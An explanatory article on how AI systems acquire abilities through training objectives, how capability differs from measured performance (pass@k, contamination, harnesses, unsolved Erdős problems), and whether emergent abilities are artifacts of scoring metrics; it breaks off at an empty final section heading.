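# Emergence and prescription in AI training: whether goals without methods produce real capability

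## Setting a goal and leaving the method open

Engineers can build an artificial intelligence system in two broad ways. They can write out the steps of a task for a computer to follow, or they can specify how to score the result and use an automatic search to find something that scores well. The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built mostly in the second way. Such a model starts as random numbers and ends up able to translate, program and do arithmetic, although nobody at the company that trained it wrote in rules for translation or addition.

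Researchers disagree about what these abilities amount to, and the disagreement is partly over terminology. The *stated objective* is the quantity that training or a test scores. The *intended task* is what the designers wanted the system to do, and the stated objective may capture only part of it. Designers *prescribe a method* when they fix how the system reaches a result, through hand-written rules, demonstrations, rewards for intermediate steps or built-in structure. *Unprescribed behaviour* is behaviour that no designer specified but that developed in training because it served the stated objective.

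### How a score turns into a method

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Each unit in the network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Training starts from random weights. The network receives an input, and a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from the desired one. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss. The training program makes these changes and repeats the process with the next batch of data. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size.

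Nothing in that loop describes how to do the task. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers specify the algorithm for learning from data but not how the network should produce a result, so people find out what a new model can do by testing it afterwards. The method exists only in the values of the weights. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, gives the example of a network that recognises cats, whose ability is spread across all the weights rather than held in any single unit or layer. That ability generally can't be written out as a list of rules.

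The usual loss for a language model comes from next-word prediction. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Suppose a web page contains "478 + 356 = 834". A model that gave the correct continuation a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. The formula contains nothing about arithmetic, but carrying correctly lowers the loss on pages with sums in them, so training favours any weights that do this. It equally favours weights that only store this particular sum. A model trained only this way is called a *base model*.

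Reinforcement learning needs no correct text to copy. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward can come late, as when a chess program receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. One result doesn't show which of the program's forty moves decided the game, so the better moves stand out only over many games. If the designer tries to help by also rewarding captured pieces, the program may learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

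Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, applies this to language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented language models. The model receives a problem and writes an answer, a program extracts the final number and compares it with the known solution, and the reward is 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises the average of

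v(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where v is the reward for answer y to problem x, KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the same loop with several answers sampled per question and rewards of 1 and 0.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to 478 + 356 and two of them end in 834. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, training makes the two correct answers more likely, in proportion to 0.75, their margin over the average, and makes the other six less likely, in proportion to 0.25. The change applies to everything in an answer, including muddled steps, because the reward is for the answer as a whole. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the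 question. RLVR therefore has to start from a model that already succeeds occasionally.

The gains in that first trial were modest. The training set had 29,946 prompts, half of them mathematics and half instructions with checkable constraints. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, probably because it had little room to improve. A weaker starting model reached the same reward in training, but the stronger one usually scored better on test problems.

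### From fixing every step to fixing only the check

How much of the method a designer fixes is a matter of degree, and adding two three-digit numbers is enough to show the range.

At one extreme, the designer writes the rule. To compute 478 + 356, the program adds 8 and 6, writes 4 and carries 1, adds 7, 5 and 1, writes 3 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 and writes 8. Because the designer has fixed every step, a wrong answer can be traced to a wrong line of code.

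Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, shows how much of a method engineers can specify by hand. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe its evaluation function, the formula that scored each position, as essentially a sum of feature values. The chip recognised about 8,000 patterns. To value a rook, it checked whether either side had a pawn on the rook's column, how well the opponent guarded the far end, and how near the column was to the centre. A rook's own pawn normally blocks it, but if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, the engineers gave the rook about half the value of an open column. They report that this exception was critical in the second game of the match. Grandmasters also compiled the opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand.

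Even so, Deep Blue chose its moves itself, by searching an average of 126 million positions a second and scoring them according to the engineers' idea of a good position. Campbell and colleagues created or tuned the large majority of its features and weights by hand, but they also used two automated aids. One of these showed that their settings for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low, so they raised those settings before the match.

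A designer can instead supply demonstrations, such as sums with the carrying written out, and train a model to predict each token. The loss penalises any departure from the written steps, so the designer has fixed the visible procedure, though not what the network computes to reproduce it. Next-word prediction on web text is a looser kind of imitation, because the text contains plenty of schoolbook arithmetic that no designer picked out. Developers also add data deliberately. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, observe that when a model does badly in some area, developers commonly collect or create more data for it, which amounts to putting in human knowledge by hand. Claims that a language model found a method unaided therefore need caution, because the training data can contain many examples of the method even when the loss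 doesn't specify one.

With *process supervision*, the model writes its own working and receives feedback on each step, and the designer decides what counts as a good intermediate result. A model that adds 478 and 356 from the left (400 + 300 = 700, 70 + 50 = 120, 8 + 6 = 14, total 834) has added correctly, but it earns full marks only if the grader accepts that method.

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. A model that gives the correct answer, 834, gets the reward whether it carried digits, worked from the left, recalled the sum or guessed. The designer chooses the problems and the program that checks the answers.

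Real training runs mix these degrees. *Tulu 3* rewards only the final answer to a mathematics problem, yet its training put eight worked examples before each GSM8K problem to encourage the model to write out its reasoning, and subtracted 10 points when a response didn't finish. *ReSyn* notes that developers sometimes add a reward for format. The KL term also keeps the model close to its starting point, which earlier training on demonstrations and preference comparisons had shaped. When the *Tulu 3* team weakened this term, the model moved further away and its average score across all the tests typically fell. So "goal only" training leaves the method open within limits that people have set, and in RLVR those limits are fairly tight.

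### What people mean by "emergent"

People often call the abilities that come out of such training emergent, and they use the word in at least three senses.

One meaning of "emergent" is "not designed". Bommasani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, call behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, makes the same point in a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, that these systems are "grown more than they are built". As CSET points out, every ability of every neural network is emergent in this sense, so the word doesn't distinguish one ability from another. Rogers and Luccioni argue that if "emergent" means the model picked the ability up from its data, "learned" would do. If it means the data contained nothing from which the model could have picked the ability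 up, they argue, someone has to show that, and they knew of no method for showing it even where the training data are public. The second meaning can't apply to addition, because the web contains so many sums.

An ability is emergent in the scale sense if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and researchers usually also claim that it appears suddenly and unpredictably. A 2022 paper by researchers mainly at Google made this usage standard. The stock example is three-digit addition, for which *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Researchers disagree about whether the jump is in the models or in the way they were scored.

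Complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, uses "emergence" in an older and stricter sense. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word for a system that has reorganised so that a new and usually smaller description predicts its behaviour without the fine detail. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows from bulk quantities such as pressure and mass, without following any molecule. Similarly, a network that adds numbers would meet this definition if it had reorganised so that one could predict its answers from "add the columns and carry", without consulting its billions of weights. A network that had stored the answers to all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers would give the same outputs, but no such description of its workings would be available.

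That memorising network is emergent in the sense of "not designed", since nobody wrote the table into it, but it fails the complexity-science test. People designed a pocket calculator down to the last circuit, yet it passes the test, because the rules of arithmetic predict its behaviour without reference to the transistors. Krakauer and colleagues accept that all engineered systems have this property, but they don't call a calculator's functions emergent, because someone intended them. They would also hardly call a language model's behaviour emergent where extensive training has in effect programmed it in.

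Suddenness is also independent of the other two senses. Fluid dynamics describes water whether or not the water changes abruptly. A program missing its last loop does nothing useful, then works all at once when the loop is added, and on Krakauer and colleagues' view that jump is no evidence of emergence. They also discuss OthelloGPT, a small network of the same type as language models, which researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board that nobody had designed, and the claim of emergence did not depend on making the network bigger. It is less clear whether OthelloGPT passes the stricter test, because a later study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that this model produces the network's moves.

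### Three questions about a good score

Calling an ability emergent tells us fairly little about it. When a trained system does something impressive, it is more useful to ask three questions: whether the ability is real or an artifact of how it was measured, whether this training created it or brought out something already present, and whether it is the ability the designers intended or another strategy that scores as well.

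The answers can differ even when the scores are the same. In a hypothetical case, a model gets 5% of three-digit sums right before RLVR and 95% after it. The checker, like the one in *Tulu 3*, takes the last number in the response as the answer.

Perhaps the untrained model usually wrote "834 is the sum of 478 and 356", and the checker took the last number, 356, as the answer and marked it wrong. In that case, RLVR taught the model to put the answer last. The model can add, as intended, but it already could before the training.

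Or perhaps none of the sums in training or in the test needed a carry, and the model learned to add each column separately and drop any overflow. It would then get 423 + 356 = 779 right but answer 724 to 478 + 356, instead of 834. The model would have a real and reliable ability other than addition, and quite possibly would owe it to the training.

Another possibility is that the test sums were also in the training set and the model memorized their answers. It would then do no better than before on new sums, so there would be no general ability to add whose origin needs explaining.

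The 95% is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a person would have to reread the untrained model's answers, then test the trained model on sums that were not in its training data, including some with carries.

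## What it takes to have a capability

A checker that takes the last number in a response as the answer can give a model 5% on sums it nearly always gets right. The 5% is the model's *performance*, its score on a given test under given conditions. Its *capability*, what it can reliably do under suitable conditions, is much higher. Much of the disagreement is about which conditions are suitable, because the same weights can score very differently with another prompt, more attempts or better tools. *Elicitation* means getting a system to show an ability it already has, by prompting, repeated sampling, tools or light training.

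### Defining a capability

Long before there were language models, cognitive scientists made a similar distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the way that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A person who knows English grammar will still garble a sentence when tired. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers should apply the same distinction when they compare people with machines. Machines that come close to human accuracy sometimes fail in strange ways, and he asked how to tell whether such a failure reflects a deep or a superficial difference in capacity. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) summarises part of the difficulty he described: testers give people and machines the task in different ways, which can hide what a system is able to do.

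A typical false-belief test asks where a character will look for an object that somebody moved while she was out of the room. A base model only continues text, so it may never answer in the required format. Researchers can instead compare the probabilities it gives to the two possible locations, such as "basket" and "box", as the next word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model that fails the formatted test may show the relevant competence in this comparison.

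Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that performance doesn't always reflect competence, since a student can do well by cheating or know the material and do badly because of panic. Psychologists watch for both errors when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who test language models watch almost exclusively for good scores without competence, probably out of a reasonable wish not to see human qualities where there are none. Researchers can also hold models to an unfair standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging a machine against an inflated picture of what people can do. For example, a researcher might expect near-perfect grammar from a network while dismissing people's grammatical mistakes as slips.

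This complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't establish when a model is competent. Without separate evidence of competence, anyone could explain away any failure as a slip. The next-word probabilities in the false-belief case are such evidence, because they come from a different measurement of the same model.

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose a conditional analysis, on which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. The definition depends on what trying means for a system that may have no intentions. On a simple reading, a model tries when its output is an attempt at the task. A base model given "478 + 356 =" at the top of a page might continue with more exercises, as a worksheet would, and that would not count as a failed attempt at addition.

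*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a definition that a program could apply. A model has a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. The capability is latent if the model doesn't meet this standard but steering or prompting can bring the behaviour out, and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it.

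These definitions give different results for a model that solves a certain problem once in a hundred tries. By Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the model lacks the capability, since one success in a hundred isn't reliable. Under Firestone's distinction, the answer depends on the other 99 attempts. If they contain correct working and a slip in copying out the result, the model has the competence and something is interfering with its performance. If they are unrelated guesses, the one success was probably luck. Under *The Master Key Hypothesis*, the answer depends on how the model's score compares with guessing. If the model also solves 1% of similar problems, that is far above chance when the answer is a ten-digit number, but far below the 25% expected from guessing on questions with four options.

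*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern across a group of similar test items. A single problem is not enough to draw a conclusion, because one failure may come from a chance error in generating the answer, an ambiguous question or a program that parsed the response incorrectly.

On the conditional analysis, a model that succeeds with only one particular prompt can still have the capability, provided the other prompts failed to make it try. Showing that they did requires evidence besides the failures, such as off-task answers. Firestone's distinction depends on what the prompt contributes. "Put the answer on the last line" removes an obstacle. "Add the units first and carry any ten" supplies part of the method, so success shows that the model can follow the procedure, though it may not have known the procedure unaided.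 *The Master Key Hypothesis* would call the capability latent, because it disappears when the prompt is reworded.

If a researcher tried a thousand special prompts on one problem and reported the one that worked, its success may be luck. Testing that prompt on new problems would show whether it was.

### How many attempts to allow

Testers often give a model several attempts. The measure *pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem it follows from the chance p that one answer is correct. One answer is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the answers are independent, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one is correct with probability

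pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01, the model solves the problem 1% of the time at k = 1 and about 50% of the time at k = 69. At k = 256, the chance that every answer is wrong is 0.99^256, or about 0.08, so the model solves the problem about 92% of the time.

In practice testers don't know p. If they sample n answers and c of them are correct, they can estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This is the share of groups of k sampled answers that include at least one correct answer. With two correct answers out of four, the estimate for k = 2 is 1 − 1/6, or about 83%.

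Over a whole test, pass@k is the average across problems, and it can separate models that have the same score at k = 1. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving each of a hundred problems per attempt, while another always solves one of them and never solves the rest. Both score 1% at k = 1. At k = 256, the first model scores about 92% and the second still scores 1%.

Whether the model with p = 0.01 can solve the problem depends partly on whether something can pick out the correct answer. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can run the model 256 times and will probably get a valid proof. A patient who asks for a diagnosis 256 times gets two or three correct answers among some 250 wrong ones and can't tell which ones are correct, so the 1% figure is the relevant one for the patient. The 92% figure describes a larger system: the model, a checker and 256 times as much computation.

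*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines know-how relative to a budget. A system knows how to reach a given level on a task at budget b if the work it needs is no more than b. The model therefore has the ability at a budget of 256 answers, with 92% reliability, but lacks it at a budget of one. This definition seems right, and it means that saying a model "can" do a task is incomplete without a budget and a success rate.

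A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Someone guessing at random on a four-option question will pick the right option within 16 guesses 99% of the time. A high score at large k is therefore evidence of ability only if the answers are hard to guess or the grader checks the working. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum success probability to separate reliable solving from lucky guesses.

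An average success rate also doesn't show whether a model has lost a capability or become less reliable at using it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a made-up model that attempts each of ten tasks four times and at first solves nine of them on every attempt. In one scenario, conditions get harder and it solves six tasks every time and the other four never. It has lost capability but is as reliable as before on the tasks it can still do. In another scenario, it still solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, so it can do everything it could before, but users can't rely on it for any task.

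### Contamination and faulty tests

Even with the attempts fixed, the test itself can be wrong. *Contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. Faulty tests often lower scores by marking correct work as wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports both problems in a test that AI companies had widely used to track their progress.

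SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each built from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code and writes a change. A program runs tests the model has not seen, and the change counts only if it passes all of them. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

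OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests also covered two others.

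Because OpenAI picked problems that its model kept failing, 59.4% probably overstates the rate of faults in the whole set. But these 82 faulty problems alone are 16.4% of the 500. A model that failed only these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. For some problems, each of the three models could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini produced the description and the fix, down to the line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so a separate judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The exercise shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but it didn't measure how many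 points of the 80.9% came from that.

The two faults can also reinforce each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the project being fixed, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A model that has memorized the real fix can pass a faulty test like this and so rank above a better programmer that fails because it worked from the description alone.

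OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited the benchmark for faults too.

### The software around the model

A language model produces text. To play a game or repair a program, it needs a *harness*, software that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls what it can see of its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can matter. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

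The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The best runs used different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

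According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under one minimal interface that favours no company, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores, although it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

If a capability is what a system can reliably do under suitable conditions, 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra can do in these games. The adapter gives the model access to its own earlier reasoning, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter adds information about the games. The 62.7% partly measures how well the model writes notes for itself. Someone who wants an assistant that works with only its own notes might still care more about the 62.7%.

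Comparing models requires testing them under the same conditions. TNW found that many reports, including its own launch coverage, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. Sol's score also depended on its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that retained reasoning and compaction together tripled Sol's results.

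A harness can add tools as well as memory. In another setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols in a maze game with guards. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools combined, and notes that its human testers had no such tools.

More computing can also raise a score. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36, while ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Whether we take seven or nine as the measure of Astra's capability again depends on the budget.

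### Problems that nobody has solved

One way to rule out memorised answers is to set problems with no known answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, did this in September 2026. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 mathematical problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. A system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof.

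Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, finding a counterexample to problem 74 for $218 and proving problem 126 for $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it, so a zero here doesn't show that a model can't do the mathematics. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems earlier in the year, its written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the Lean library lacked.

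Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying setups, which raised the total from two solved problems to five. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper on the benchmark, that Astra solved problem 74 in six of six attempts, problem 126 in four of four, problem 1 in two of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the larger budgets account for much of the increase.

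Another 56 problems had between two and five attempts each, 172 in all, and every attempt failed. These failures make it unlikely that Astra often solves such problems at these budgets, but they don't rule out a 1% success rate. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, 172 failures in a row would still happen about 18% of the time.

A success is limited evidence of where the ability came from. It rules out copying a complete published proof, but only if the problem really was open. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that AI systems had several times "solved" an Erdős problem, and somebody then found an existing solution in the literature. This is less likely with these 68 problems, because mathematicians have studied most of them closely for decades.

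The repeated solutions to problem 126 are further evidence against recall. The problem concerns how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a better bound. Astra proved that the number grows at least as fast as a power of n, using three apparently distinct arguments that gave exponents of 1/8, 1/3 and 1/2. A system reciting one stored proof would be unlikely to produce three different exponents.

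But Adamczewski and Bloom observe that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that a small change to a known method that everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. All three arguments for problem 126 use elementary methods. The agent could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, so some of the techniques may have come from those papers rather than the model's weights. Mathematicians will need time to work out how much of the five solutions is new.

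A list of solved problems also cannot show which stage of training produced the ability to solve them. All five models worked in the same harness under nominally the same limits, so the difference in their results probably comes from the models themselves. But that difference could come from next-word prediction, later reinforcement learning or both.

The number of solved problems has grown quickly since. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results from an unreleased model. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company had posed about 4,000 problems and claimed to have solved 372. Only 127 of these came with machine-checkable proofs, and OpenAI did not publish data on the failures. Elicitation played some part too. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the prompt told the model to produce a full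 solution even if the problem was "open".

By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many of them in OpenAI's release. That figure isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because it combines results from different systems, budgets and numbers of attempts. The published proofs may also enter the training data of later models. To address this, Epoch leaves out any problem solved before a model's training data cutoff and compares all models on the rest.

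## Whether sudden abilities are produced by the metric

When researchers test a series of models that differ mainly in size, scores on some tasks stay near chance across most of the series and then climb steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of these cases and treated them as one phenomenon. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the models change suddenly or the scoring makes a gradual change look sudden.

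### Abilities that appear with size

Wei and colleagues use "emergent" in the scale sense, for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They add that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the trend from smaller models. Many of their cases use few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples in the prompt, such as "123 + 456 = 579", and then asks a new question without training the model further.

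The standard example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of OpenAI language models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracy under 1% for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, lists the last two as the largest models in the family, so the curve has no points between them, despite a thirteenfold difference in size.

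A model's failure at a task can mislead people about what larger models will be able to do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the design changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

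The model size at which an ability appears varies with the family of models and the way of testing. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored close to chance, possibly because PaLM had better training data. In models fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the task) to write out intermediate steps, the steps began to help with eight-digit sums at only 40 million parameters. So the claim that "addition emerges at 13 billion parameters" applies to one family of models tested in one way.

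### How a smooth rise can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that a steep curve can come from the way researchers score the answers. They start from the well-supported finding that a language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows. They then suppose that the loss on each token of an answer does the same, for example as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, that probability is

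p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and the test gives credit only if all of them are right, a rule called exact match. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the expected score is p^L. A tester who counts wrong tokens instead expects to find L(1 − p) of them. For an answer of five tokens, the two measures compare like this:

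| Chance that each token is right (p) | Exact match (p^5) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, p rises by 0.2 and the number of wrong tokens falls by one, but the exact-match score rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. A researcher who plotted only exact match would see several models that can't do the task followed by one that can.

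The same arithmetic shrinks the jump in GPT-3's addition scores. If we roughly model each answer as three digits that are right or wrong independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. That is still a large improvement, but most of it falls in the untested gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so we can't tell from these three scores whether the change there was sudden.

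Multiple-choice tests have no long answer to get right, so for them the argument relies on a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model of scale s has a continuous score Z_s, the test counts a success only when Z_s exceeds a threshold τ, and the reported accuracy is the probability that Z_s > τ. For example, if a model raises its probability for the correct option from 0.30 to 0.35 while the most likely wrong option stays at 0.33, its answer changes from wrong to right. This explains a jump on one question, but the average over thousands of questions jumps only if many of them cross their thresholds at about the same model size.

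The assumption that token errors are independent is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote. They defend it as an approximation that produces curves like the published ones. A model that drops the carries in 478 + 356 gets two digits wrong by making one kind of mistake. When errors cluster like this, exact match is higher than p^L. If the tokens were always all right or all wrong together, exact match would equal p and the metric would cause no distortion. At p = 0.7, a model would then get 70% of five-token answers right, rather than the 17% predicted by independence.

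A more important question is whether p really rises smoothly. Scaling laws describe the average loss over a vast range of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text. Ganguli and colleagues point out that performance on such a small part can change quickly while the average changes smoothly, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages. Researchers therefore have to check whether p rises smoothly on each task, because a smooth average loss doesn't establish that it does.

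Wei and colleagues had already run a similar check on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. The loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. They conceded that exact match can hide gradual progress, but thought this was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps. Jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, and the scoring of final answers doesn't explain why the quality of intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance.

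### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on the GPT-3 family, the models that had made the claim famous. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored the answers by exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped suddenly as the models grew. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer, and found that performance improved gradually with size.

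They also generated more test questions. A model with p = 0.3 in the table above would most likely get none of 100 questions right, so it would seem unable to do the task. On the larger tests, every GPT-3 model scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer at roughly the rate that p^L implies.

The rescoring shows that the smaller models were getting better at something before their exact-match scores moved, but it is less clear that they were getting better at addition. The last digit of a sum needs no carrying, and a model can often guess the first digit from the size of the numbers, so partial credit can rise without any progress on carrying. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested only four model sizes. The step from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters is a factor of 26, and a sudden change between those two sizes would not show.

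For models that companies had not made public, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analysed published BIG-Bench results. It used an "emergence score" that divides the total change in results across model sizes by the median step between neighbouring sizes. A steady rise of 0, 27, 53 and 80 gives a score of about 3, while a sudden jump, as in 0, 1, 2 and 80, gives 80. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a separate list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand.

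That 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. If nearly all of them do, the figure would be high even if the metric had no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench often scores a task by several metrics, and they take the lack of jumps under the others as evidence for their view. They also warn that, with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some series will look like jumps by chance.

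"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored LaMDA's outputs directly, since they were available. On tasks where LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

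Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs make steadily smaller errors as they grow. When the researchers instead counted the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the same networks showed a sharp jump. Networks that classify handwritten characters also showed one when credit required getting several characters right together. These experiments prove that a metric can produce a sudden jump, but not that it did so in any given language model. The rescored GPT-3 and LaMDA answers are better evidence for that.

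### What the argument leaves standing

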